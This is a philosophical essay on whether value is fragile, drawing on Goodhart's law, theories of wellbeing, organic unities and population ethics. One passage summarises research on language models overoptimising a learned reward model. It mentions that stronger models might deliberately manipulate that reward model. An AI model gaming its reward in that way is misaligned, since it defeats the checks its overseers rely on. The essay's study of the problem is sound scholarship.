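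Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. If you pick basketball players by height alone, some of them will play badly. You can correct for this by expecting less of them than their height suggests, and taller people will still be better players on average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, would have been a poor choice of player because he needed leg braces to walk.

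More searching can lead to a worse choice, as a numerical example shows. Suppose possible designs for a galaxy have true values between 0 and 10, and a civilisation rates nearly all of them correctly. One design in a million has a flaw that raises its rating by a random amount, up to a million points. A civilisation that compares a hundred designs has a one in ten thousand chance of encountering a flawed one, so it will almost certainly choose a good design. A civilisation that compares a billion will find about a thousand flawed designs and choose the one with the largest error. On average, that design's true value will be no higher than that of a design picked at random.

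In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as optimisation of the measure increases. They prove that this change depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, which means how likely very large errors are. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. They distinguish a weak version of the law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

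This makes fragility a claim about how a civilisation's errors are distributed across every possible arrangement of matter, and nobody has measured that distribution. A defender of fragility can fairly answer that mature technology makes an enormous number of arrangements possible, most of them unlike anything that shaped people's values, so it would be surprising if none were badly misrated.

### Would someone else's best future be worthless to you?

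The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. As he reconstructs it, if you maximise a slightly wrong value after it has stopped correlating with true value, you should expect only as much true value as a random arrangement of matter would contain. If a random arrangement is worth nothing, you should expect no true value. He adds that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

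This reasoning applies to any kind of agent and any set of values. In Carlsmith's general formulation, if A and B, who could both be human, have slightly different values even after each has thought them through, we should by default expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to be worth little by B's.

Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups support many of the same charities today, but Carlsmith observes that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Even two classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about which experience is best might each think the other's ideal universe was nearly worthless. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to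 train lines that share a route through the middle of a city but can end on opposite sides of the map.

Carlsmith takes value fragility to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values is fatal, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, because a book or a love affair might change you a little. Your only hope would be to become dictator immediately. He takes this as a sign that some of the premises need changing, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips.

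Carlsmith has several reasons for doubt, which are easier to assess one by one than the general claim is. One is that people whose values differ now might come to agree after enough reflection, leaving no difference to magnify. Fragility is a separate issue because it concerns what happens if the difference remains. Carlsmith expects slightly different versions of one person often to end up with the same values, but warns that convergence among people in general is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly.

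Fragility also fails for some pairs of values. If A wants as many paperclips as possible and B wants at least one, B will be satisfied with a future optimised for A's values, though A may be disappointed with one optimised for B's. Somebody who mainly wants the universe not to contain suffering has little to fear from a random arrangement of matter, which would mostly be rock and gas. And if A cares even a little about B's values being satisfied, A may set some resources aside for B. One per cent of the galaxies would be ample if B's wishes were modest, but if B's values were linear in resources, it would give B only 1% of the value that all the galaxies could provide.

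The usual example, an agent that makes paperclips, may exaggerate the problem. Paperclips are about as far from human values as a goal can be, so such an agent produces nothing we want even if it optimises only weakly. But slightly different ideas of honesty or kindness would lead to much the same behaviour in a wide range of situations, and it might take extreme optimisation to make the behaviour differ. It is unclear how extreme it would have to be, and it isn't obvious that every powerful agent will optimise that hard, though people with the right values would presumably want to come close.

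### Grace's comparison with faces

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, objects to the examples that made the claim famous, in which a writer lists what matters and leaves out something vital, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. But a hundred people working for a hundred years might produce a very good description. A machine-learning system, which learns from examples instead of a written description, produces imperfect faces that still look very much like faces. Grace expects values learned this way to be slightly wrong throughout, and therefore to destroy much less of the future's value than leaving out something vital would.

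This is close to the distinction between omission and misweighting, and the arithmetic supports her. In the square-root example, a learner that got every weight wrong by a factor of two would do much better than a writer who forgot half the goods. If the learner's errors were small everywhere, the inequality above would guarantee a good result. The disagreement is about whether the errors are small everywhere or only on cases like those the learner was trained on.

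Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, replied that he would be impressed when the image a system rated most face-like looked human. A face generator produces typical faces, which stay within the range of its training examples, but an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring image, which may lie far outside that range. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, without further constraints, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses a face generator that way, and that generators don't produce monsters when you ask them for faces.

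Both sides seem to be right about the systems they have in mind. A civilisation that learned what good lives are like and then created more of them would be using its values as a generator. It would avoid the strange extremes, but also miss any arrangement far better than the good lives it already knew. A civilisation that searched for the most valuable possible arrangement of matter would take the risk Soares describes. People with linear values have a strong reason to search, because any improvement in the design would be repeated in every galaxy.

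Experiments with language models give some evidence about what happens to learned values under optimisation. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train a language model to give answers that score well or select the answers that do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies how a separate "gold" score, standing in for true quality, changes as optimisation against the learned score increases. It gives the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because they tend to be better, when they are better only because informative answers tend to be longer. Choosing answers by this score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

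The example shows how a learner can go wrong without leaving out anything obvious, but not how much of a future's value would survive. The gold score is itself only a substitute for quality, and an answer that scores badly is very different from a galaxy without friendship. The paper also warns against extrapolating its results, because the models it used were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and stronger ones might do so.

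Another reply to Grace is that people may be unable to supply the examples a learner would need. They can supply pictures of faces because they can recognise faces. But they have never seen a civilisation at technological maturity, and they disagree about experience machines and about whether copies of a happy mind add value. A learner could therefore reproduce human judgements perfectly and still have nothing to copy in the cases that matter most. For this reason, some critics worry more about our ignorance of human values than about their complexity.

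Others objected that "close" has no fixed meaning, since two descriptions of value can look nearly identical to a person and still imply very different ideal futures. A later reviewer of Grace's post argued that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so it makes no sense to ask whether value is fragile without specifying the errors and the sort of agent that acts on them. The table above supports this, since the same small mistake loses a quarter of 1% of the value in one column and all of it in the other.

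Grace also objects that the argument assumes a single sudden seizure of power, after which nobody can correct anything. If powerful systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. She notes that the world is already full of imperfectly aligned agents, including companies and political movements, and that laws and social pressure keep most of them from doing their worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy gives this some theoretical support, since repeated correction works in their model if the world changes slowly enough for people to respond.

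Grace suspects that by the time correction stops, the remaining errors might be small enough for us to recognise the future as a wondrous utopia, though not the very best one. A defender of fragility can accept this, because such a utopia can still score close to zero if value is linear in resources.

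## Whether losing one good makes the others worthless

If a civilisation forgets friendship and none arises by accident, the value of everything else it makes depends on how the values of different goods combine. In the extreme case, a good is essential, and its complete absence makes the whole worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes three futures that each lack one good he considers essential.

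In one imagined future, a mind with nearly all of our values but no boredom replays a single highly optimised experience forever. In another, a mind seeks the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are true. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. In the last, an optimiser with no conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys.

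Yudkowsky thinks a single loss of this kind can make the future "null". He had been more cautious in *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month. There he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of important human qualities, and wrote that losing one of them would lose *most* of the future's expected value. The difference matters because even a small fraction of the value of the best feasible future could be vast.

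Philosophers disagree about these futures partly because they disagree about wellbeing, meaning what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Hedonists think only pleasure counts, and desire theorists think it is good for you to get what you want. Objective-list theorists think several things are good for you whether or not you want them. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, achievement and autonomy as examples. Using these theories to judge a whole future also requires assuming that futures are good because of the lives in them, which not everyone accepts.

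### How a whole can differ from its parts

*The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive if the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. If value is additive, losing friendship removes the value of friendship but leaves the value of the other goods unchanged.

G. E. Moore rejected additivity in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that some wholes, which he called organic unities, differ in value from the sum of the values their parts would have alone. He thought that a beautiful object has comparatively little value if nobody is conscious of it, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is a great good. A whole can also be worse than its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* gives the example of pleasure at someone's suffering, which Moore counted as bad even though he thought pleasure itself was always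 good.

Thomas Hurka, in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle of organic unities. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their values and the whole has an additional value of its own. On the conditionality reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts themselves can change in value when they enter a whole, and the whole has no additional value. Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same total value for a whole.

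They have very different implications for essential goods, though. Suppose a galaxy has 10 units of happiness but no friendship, and friendship is essential. On the conditionality reading, happiness has no value there. On the holistic reading, if happiness is worth something by itself, the whole must have an additional value of exactly −10 to bring the total to zero. With a million units of happiness, the additional value must be exactly −1,000,000, and it is hard to see why the two should always cancel. The alternative is that happiness never had any value of its own, and all the value lay in the combination. *Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore's view that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. A defender of essential goods who accepts this view has to say that happiness alone was always worthless.

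Other philosophers doubt that Moore's principle is true, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* argues against it partly through a long discussion of Schadenfreude. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the additive view, on which the value of something is the sum of the values of its features. Whether value is additive may matter less than it seems to, because a defender of additivity can choose which features to count. If the basic good is "someone consciously enjoying something beautiful", the values of such episodes can add up, but removing consciousness still removes every episode. So a good can be essential even on an additive view, if it is an ingredient of all the others.

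People also assume additivity when they compare two cases that differ in one respect and conclude how much that respect matters. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that the conclusion carries over to other cases only if the factors add up, and they might interact instead. Yudkowsky's futures can be used for such comparisons because each resembles a good future with one thing removed. If you agree that nothing of worth remains in the unconscious galaxy, it follows that consciousness is necessary there, but not that consciousness is the only thing that matters.

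The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some hedonists make that mistake. They ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good without enjoyment, answer no, and conclude that only the enjoyment had value. But something can be worthless alone and still add to the value of a whole, as a left shoe does to a pair.

### Theories that require enjoyment and a worthwhile object

Parfit suggested that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, mutual love or awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things. Having them without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, would then have little or no value. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* describes the strict form of this idea as a joint-necessity model, in which something contributes to your wellbeing if and only if it is objectively good and you engage with it in the right way, for instance by enjoying it. Each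 factor therefore contributes nothing when the other is absent.

*On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) adds the requirement that the pleasure be pleasure *in* the worthwhile thing. If you read poetry while enjoying a piece of chocolate, you have a worthwhile activity and a pleasure at the same time, but you aren't enjoying the poetry. A galaxy could therefore hold a vast amount of bliss in some minds and a vast amount of joyless understanding in others, and still have no value on a joint-necessity theory.

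These theories might look like the ideal support for value fragility, but they support it only for some goods. For simplicity, let enjoyment spread evenly over whatever worthwhile things a life contains:

wellbeing = enjoyment × (knowledge + love + beauty)

On a theory of this kind, removing enjoyment leaves nothing of value, but removing love leaves the value of enjoyed knowledge and enjoyed beauty intact. A civilisation that lost friendship might therefore lose a lot of value, but its galaxy wouldn't be worthless.

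The usual objection is that one good is plainly worth something without the other. Woodard reports an example from Brad Hooker, in which a man called Ajay already has some success in worthwhile pursuits and then discovers a drink that he savours each night before bed. It seems odd to deny that the drink makes his life slightly better. Alexander Sarch makes the same point about achievement, with a person who can't feel pleasure or pain but achieves many remarkable things. Surely that life goes better than one spent joylessly watching paint dry.

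Hurka finds Sarch's example persuasive but offers a more realistic one, in which Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and takes no pleasure in the golf itself. He suspects that people who see no value in such golf may be picturing a completely joyless life, so he adds that Woods has plenty of love and physical pleasure and enjoys walking down the fairways in the sun. A strict joint-necessity theory implies that Woods's life would be no worse if he earned the same money by counting blades of grass, which Hurka finds hard to accept.

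Defenders can reject the intuition, as hedonists do when someone praises an achievement that nobody enjoyed. Shelly Kagan, who is attracted to the idea that wellbeing consists in enjoying objective goods, allows that unenjoyed goods may make someone's *life* better without making the person better off. He also suggests that every sensory pleasure might involve enjoying the goodness of one's own body. The theory could then count Ajay's pleasure in his drink towards his wellbeing, but this explanation seems far-fetched for the pleasure of counting grains of sand.

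Woodard concludes that hybrid theories don't need joint necessity, because each factor can raise the value of the other and still be worth something by itself. If E is enjoyment and G is the goodness of its object, the formula E + G + E × G has this property. With 3 of each, wellbeing is 15, and taking away G leaves 3, a fifth of the original. Under the strict formula E × G, wellbeing starts at 9 and falls to zero. Enjoyment and goodness are complements in value under both formulas, but only the strict one makes either of them essential.

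### One experience, repeated forever

Bramble (2016), a hedonist, would partly agree with Yudkowsky about repetition. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, he argues that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing qualitatively new into a person's life in terms of pleasure, add nothing in themselves to that person's lifetime wellbeing. The table compares his view with the others.

| Theory | One experience repeated forever | Feelings with nothing behind them | Discoveries with nobody conscious |
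|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hedonism | Can be ideal | Can be ideal | Worthless |
| Bramble's hedonism | Only the first run counts | Good if the pleasures are rich and varied | Worthless |
| Simple desire theory | The mind gets what it wants | The mind gets what it wants | Depends on whether an unconscious system can have desires that matter |
| Objective list that includes pleasure | Pleasure remains, and perhaps more | Pleasure remains | Knowledge and achievement may remain |
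| Strict joint necessity | Depends on what the experience is of | Worthless | Worthless |

For a standard hedonist, repeating the best possible experience in every galaxy is the best anyone could do. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly saw no reason not to turn into "orgasmium", meaning matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, once we have met our other obligations. Simple desire theorists also see nothing bad in this for a mind that wants it, though critics of their theory will take this as further evidence against it. Richard Kraut describes a man who hires workers and trucks to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt, and thinks that satisfying this desire does nothing for the man's wellbeing.

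Bramble developed his claim in answer to Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends many years in a pigsty having sex with the pigs and greatly enjoys it. Feldman stipulates that Porky never feels pain, loneliness or boredom. His life still doesn't seem to go very well, however long it lasts. Bramble thinks this is partly because bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while every new friend, idea or novel brings its own kind of pleasure. He accepts that your hundredth identical cup of coffee may refresh you and keep you going until something new comes along, but he thinks it has no value beyond that.

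*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for the view that repeated pleasures don't make a life better. If repeated pains don't count either, then of two people who have already felt every kind of pleasure and pain, one could spend eternity in bliss and the other in agony, and their lives would be equally good. If repeated pains do count, defenders of the view need to explain why pains and pleasures differ so much, and they are left with implausible advice about how to make a life go as well as possible.

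Even if Bramble is right, fewer futures are worthless on his view than on Yudkowsky's. Suppose the experience is worth 10 to whoever has it. When one mind repeats it a trillion times, a standard hedonist counts 10 trillion and Bramble counts 10, which is next to nothing on the scale of galaxies. But a civilisation could run a trillion separate minds that each have the experience once. It would be new in every life, and since Bramble's claim is about what adds value to a single life, it gives no reason to discount any of them. Calling that galaxy worthless would require a principle about variety between lives.

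Such a principle would make novelty an unusual good, because it is a relation among the parts of a future and no single part can contain it. Whether a future counts as novel also depends on how finely you divide it. Yudkowsky points out that we don't mind breathing the same way for decades, and that playing one level of a video game forever is still repetitive if the pixels change colour slightly each time. He suggests that we should want novelty at the scales in between, where there is something new to learn. Aliens with a stricter sense of boredom might look at one day of one human's life and have no interest in the rest of humanity. Other commenters doubted that humans hold this standard, since many people happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

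The length of the repeated experience also matters. A mind that replays one second of bliss experiences nothing new after that second, whereas a mind that replays a rich century of friendships and discoveries experiences a good deal of novelty before the century repeats. It is therefore much easier to believe that the one-second future is worthless.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal human life would become meaningless. His example was Elina Makropulos, a woman in an opera who has lived for 300 years and run out of things that could still matter to someone with her character. Williams's argument doesn't help Yudkowsky here, because it is about human desires wearing out, and this mind's desires never do. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, doubts that repetition is the main danger even for humans. He thinks the greater threat is that the things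 we value might disappear from the world.

*Against Against Boredom* gives a different reason for keeping boredom, using a toy model in which an agent's situation is better the more future states it can reach. The agent feels pleasure when that number rises. Adding a constant to its reward could make it feel blissful even when stuck, but wouldn't improve its situation. The author therefore objects that eliminating boredom optimises for our feelings and not for our wellbeing. A hedonist will reply that the author has merely assumed that feelings aren't what makes a situation good. If the author is right, though, the mind without boredom is worse off than it feels, but this is far from showing that its existence is worthless.

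### Feelings with nothing behind them

Yudkowsky compares the mind in his second future to someone in an experience machine. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, this machine can give you any experiences you like, including those of writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. You won't remember plugging in, so knowing about the machine won't spoil the experiences. Nozick argued that if hedonism were true, plugging in for life would be at least as good for you as any alternative. Most people feel that it would be worse than some alternatives.

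Hedonists usually answer that the feeling misleads us. We may fail to imagine a machine that never malfunctions, dislike the technology, or prefer the life we already have. Bramble finds these explanations incomplete and proposes that the machine might be unable to supply the best pleasures. Someone who doesn't love you will sooner or later get small things wrong, such as when to comfort you and when to be patient, so in real life you have to be loved to get the full pleasures of love. His reply doesn't help with Yudkowsky's mind, which by stipulation has the feelings people most enjoy. If those feelings are as rich and varied as the originals, Bramble has to say that the mind is doing well.

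Nozick's argument also proves less than Yudkowsky needs. To refute hedonism, Nozick only has to show that some other life would be *better* than life in the machine. You can agree with him and still think that life in the machine would be very good, and far better than no life. An objective-list theorist will typically say this, since the machine takes away the friendship and the discoveries but leaves the pleasure.

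If strict joint necessity is right, the second future should be worthless, but Hurka gives a counterexample. Aristotle took pleasure in what he falsely believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. Pleasure is the right attitude to have towards knowledge, and Hurka sees no reason to deny that Aristotle's pleasure was significantly good. Similarly, if you are pleased by what you wrongly believe is someone else's success, your pleasure is still kind. On this view, a mind that feels joy at having helped a friend still has something of real value, even though the friend doesn't exist.

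Yudkowsky calls this future boring and repetitive, because the mind's sense of endless novelty is false too. The future therefore lacks both novelty and contact with reality, and a reader who finds it worthless can't tell which loss is responsible. A fairer test would give the mind experiences that were illusory but always new.

### Discoveries with nobody to make them

Hedonists of every kind accept Yudkowsky's verdict on the unconscious optimiser. Bramble's argument for hedonism starts from the principle that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects what your experiences are like, which implies that verdict. He defends the principle by arguing that if fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could do so after they died. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson would then have had fairly fortunate lives, because their success since has been enormous.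 But we think their lives were unfortunate, partly because the success came too late for them to know about it.

People who think that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves can more easily disagree, because they already believe that these things can benefit someone who doesn't enjoy them. But the claim that they have value when there is no one at all is stronger, and the examples don't quite support it. Sarch's joyless achiever can't feel pleasure, but he could still be conscious. It is also unclear whether an optimiser with no inner life *knows* anything or merely stores information that would be knowledge if somebody had it.

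Moore came closest to dissenting. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and held that it is better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, a galaxy of magnificent structures with no conscious beings in it would have some value, though by his own account not much.

Yudkowsky isn't sure this future is possible, since consciousness still confuses him. The same doubt applies to Bostrom's worry that competition might produce a rich society with nobody conscious in it. If every system capable of real discovery has to be conscious, the third future can't happen, but consciousness could still be essential.

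### How much one loss costs

Economists have a standard formula for goods that partly make up for one another, the constant-elasticity function:

V = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The higher ρ is, the better a plentiful good can make up in value for a scarce one. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures this. At ρ = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes in value, and the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the left-and-right-shoes case, where only the scarcest good matters.

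Take n equally weighted goods that cost the same to make, and one unit of resources. The best plan for any ρ below 1 is to make 1/n of each, which gives V = 1/n. A civilisation that forgets one good makes 1/(n − 1) of each of the others. Each weight is still 1/n, so:

V = ((n − 1)/n)^(1/ρ) × 1/(n − 1)

Dividing this by 1/n gives the share of the optimum that survives:

share kept = ((n − 1)/n)^(1/ρ − 1)

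| ρ | Elasticity | Lose one of two goods | Lose one of ten goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 0 or below | 1 or below | 0% | 0% |

The row for ρ = 0.5 uses square roots, like the earlier example in which a civilisation that forgot one of two goods kept 71% of the value. Here the civilisation keeps 50%, because the formula squares the sum of the roots so that doubling all resources doubles the value. The two versions rank futures in the same order but differ in how much better one future is than another, which matters when choosing between gambles.

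Multiplying out the square for two goods gives a version of Moore's holistic reading:

V = x/4 + y/4 + √(xy)/2

Each good has some value of its own, and having both adds further value. Hurka describes a similar middle position, a "balancing" view on which a little extra knowledge is worth more to you the less of it you have compared with pleasure. He notes that an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, make up for having no knowledge. The same is true in the formula when ρ is above 0, but when ρ is 0 or lower, no amount of one good can make up for having none of the other.

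A civilisation can still lose nearly all possible value without lacking an essential good. With two goods and ρ = 0.1, omitting one leaves 0.2% of the optimal value, although neither good meets the definition of essential. Fragility requires only that goods are poor enough substitutes in value, or few enough, for one omission to do great damage.

Elasticity need not be constant, either. Woodard describes a theory by Jennifer Hawkins in which your informed preferences matter most as long as you feel reasonably well, but your feelings take priority below a certain point. No single value of ρ can represent this theory. A good might be easy to replace when plentiful but impossible to replace when nearly gone.

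### A trace of the missing good

These figures assume that the forgotten good disappears completely. By-products can change them dramatically. Suppose there are two goods and V = √(xy), the case where ρ = 0 and both goods are essential. Resources spent on either good also yield the other at by-product rate s. A civilisation that aims only at x gets x = 1 and y = s, so V = √s. An even split gives (1 + s)/2 of each, which is the best possible, so the civilisation keeps:

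share kept = √s ÷ ((1 + s)/2)

| By-product rate s | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| One in a million | 50% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a by-product rate of 0.3, as in the early example of happiness and knowledge, a civilisation that ignores an essential good loses only a sixth of the value. At 0.01, it keeps a fifth. At one in a million, the outcome is close to worthless, even though the good is never completely absent. So when goods are essential, the dispute about by-products has to be about the rate's order of magnitude, and it isn't enough to say that the rate is small.

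How much value remains also depends on the number of other goods. If there are ten equally weighted essential goods and the civilisation forgets one, a by-product rate of one in a million leaves about 35% of the optimum, compared with 0.2% when there are two. This is because the missing good has a weight of only a tenth, and the tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25. Losing an essential good entirely always leaves no value, but being very short of one may still leave a substantial amount. The phrase "a single blow" is persuasive largely because it leads us to imagine that the good is completely gone.

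### An index that switched from adding to multiplying

The United Nations Development Programme faced a similar choice on a smaller scale. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score for each country. Before 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a high income could fully make up for short lives. In 2010 the programme switched to a geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, to make the components imperfect substitutes.

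Zimbabwe shows how much this can matter. In the 2010 figures it had a life expectancy of 47 years and an income of $176 per person, barely above the $163 that the index treated as zero. It scored about 0.43 for health, 0.52 for education and just over 0.01 for income. The arithmetic mean of these is 0.32, and the geometric mean is 0.14.

In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion objected to what the new formula implied about the value of life in poor countries. Because the formula multiplies its components, improving the others barely raises the score when one is close to zero. An extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe added about as much to its score as an extra 50 cents of income per head, while in the richest countries a year was worth thousands of dollars. A poor country whose health system collapsed could see its index rise after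 slight economic growth. Ravallion argued that the programme could have avoided most of this with another formula that still made substitution imperfect. One such formula would apply diminishing returns to each component and then add them up.

Anyone who thinks friendship is essential has to accept trade-offs like these on a much larger scale. In a galaxy with almost no friendship, doubling the happiness of a trillion people would add very little, and a slight increase in friendship could add more. Some people will accept that, while others will conclude, as Ravallion did about the index, that the formula is wrong.

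The index also shows why the choice of zero point matters. The $163 was the lowest income on record, and a country at that level would have scored zero however healthy and well educated its people were. Moving a zero point changes every total by the same amount when goods are added, but can make a poor result worthless when they are multiplied. Nobody has said where zero is for friendship. Bostrom's future traders, who cooperate without any warmth, might have a little friendship or none, and if friendship is essential, the value of their whole civilisation could depend on which is true.

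### What would show that a good is essential

The scale of value based on gambles can test whether you think friendship is essential. If it is, a friendless galaxy of wonderfully happy people is worth exactly as much as extinction. A one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future, and otherwise extinction, must then be better than the certainty of that galaxy. If you would refuse the gamble, you value the galaxy at least a billionth as much as the best feasible future, so you don't think friendship is essential, however important you think it is. It helps to imagine choosing before any of these people exist, so that reluctance to kill them doesn't influence the answer.

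A fair test also has to remove the other effects of losing the good. People without friends are usually lonely, so a reader who pictures a galaxy without friendship may be reacting to the misery of loneliness. Feldman rules out boredom and loneliness for Porky, and Hurka gives Woods a life full of other pleasures, so that only one thing is missing in each case.

Even with these precautions, intuition can't always tell whether losing one good makes the others worthless. With ten goods and ρ = 0.01, losing one leaves about 0.003% of the value, which nobody can intuitively distinguish from zero. Adding more of the other goods would separate the cases in principle, because the value would grow without limit when ρ is above 0 and stay at zero otherwise. But the amounts soon become too large for anyone to have reliable intuitions about them.

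Better evidence would come from looking at what goods are made of. A good is essential if it is an ingredient of everything else that has value, and you can investigate that without judging the worth of whole galaxies. There is no pleasure without consciousness. If friendship and the appreciation of beauty also need someone to experience them, consciousness is essential on nearly every list of goods, and the main exceptions are lists that include unseen beauty or unfelt achievement. Contact with reality is an ingredient of knowledge and friendship but not of pleasure, so whether it is essential depends on whether pleasure has value alone. Novelty is part of discovery, but you can go on understanding a theorem or loving a friend with very little of it. Friendship has the weakest claim of the four to being essential, because someone alone in a galaxy could still understand it and find it beautiful.

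## Treating the future's value as a product of factors

Besides deciding which things are good, a civilisation has to decide how many people to create, which beings have rights and who owns the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a bad answer to any one of these questions could lose most of the future's value, even if everyone alive is rich, free and content. They model this by giving the future a score on each question and multiplying the scores.

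Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by noting that people with very different moral outlooks already think today's world falls far short of what it could be. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die each year from preventable diseases, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists to extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. They add that past societies kept slaves and subjugated women because of what people believed, not because resources were short, and that even the victims often didn't recognize these practices as wrong.

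This is good evidence that severe moral errors are common and easy to miss, but weaker evidence about how much value a single error loses. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that, according to each outlook, a significant fraction of the world's potential value is lost. When the factors are multiplied together, losing a third is very different from losing 99%.

They also suspect that people overestimate how close an ideal society is. Someone may think life would be almost perfect with one problem solved, then solve it and find plenty left to want. A society that reached an apparent utopia might raise its standards in the same way, but the later standard wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

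### Three questions without a safe answer

A cautious civilisation might look for answers that nearly every reasonable moral view would accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such answers often don't exist.

Take population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive. Suppose the same resources could support either of these populations:

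| Population | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion lives at wellbeing 100 | 1,000 billion | 980 billion |
| 10 trillion lives at wellbeing 1 | 10,000 billion | −10,000 billion |

On the total view, the smaller population wastes 90% of the available value, while on the critical-level view the larger one is far worse than extinction. Both views assign zero value to creating nobody. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill, finm and Forethought, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), a forum summary of the essay, adds that philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several principles that each seem obvious. Waiting for a theory that nobody objects to therefore won't help.

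The treatment of digital beings, minds that run on computers, is just as awkward. If people own digital beings like software, those beings may have much worse lives than they could have had. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their lives and want to do their work. If death is bad in itself, switching them off after each task could mean death on an enormous scale. But if they get full rights, including the vote, they may multiply until they outvote everyone else. On a view that gives human values special importance, this could lose almost all of the future's value.

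A compromise could let them own property but not vote, which might be unjust. A civilisation could also refuse to create them, which would prevent any mistreatment but give up all the good lives they might have lived, in places where humans would struggle to survive.

The last factor is the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist's ideal galaxy may be nearly worthless to an objective-list theorist. A hedonist would see a galaxy full of rich lives of striving and achievement as a tremendous waste of resources that could have produced more bliss. A galaxy of beings who get everything they want but feel little pleasure would satisfy only the desire theorist.

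Theories of wellbeing that agree closely today could disagree badly later. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to mathematical curves, many of which can pass through the same few points and then diverge wildly outside that range. Theories become popular by fitting people's intuitions about familiar lives, so their agreement about those lives is little evidence of what they imply for newly designed minds.

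### The rest of the list

Moorhouse and MacAskill name ten more possible errors and expect they have missed many others. A civilisation might let whoever arrives first keep the galaxies, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy. It might create identical lives when variety matters, allow too much inequality, or fix its values before anyone has thought them through. Some errors are more esoteric, such as mishandling infinite value, wrongly ignoring the possibility that we live in a simulation, or failing to make deals with distant civilisations it can never contact.

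The remaining error is to care less about later years simply because they are later. A civilisation in the year 2100 that discounts each successive year by 2% would accept a gain next year in return for a loss half as large every year for a million years, starting in 2300. With discounting, the losses add up to 0.44 of the gain. Without it, they are about 500,000 times the gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill's version starts the losses in 2250. A civilisation discounting at 2% would narrowly refuse that trade, but their point holds with the later start date.

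Some of these questions have safer answers than others. If variety does not matter, a galaxy of varied lives might still keep most of its value, provided that variety takes few resources. A civilisation could also hedge by giving half its galaxies to hedonists and half to objective-list theorists. If value is linear in resources, each side then gets about half the value it could have had.

Hedging becomes much less effective as the number of questions grows. If a civilisation splits its galaxies evenly between two answers to each of five questions, and makes each split independently, only one galaxy in 32 has the right answer to all five.

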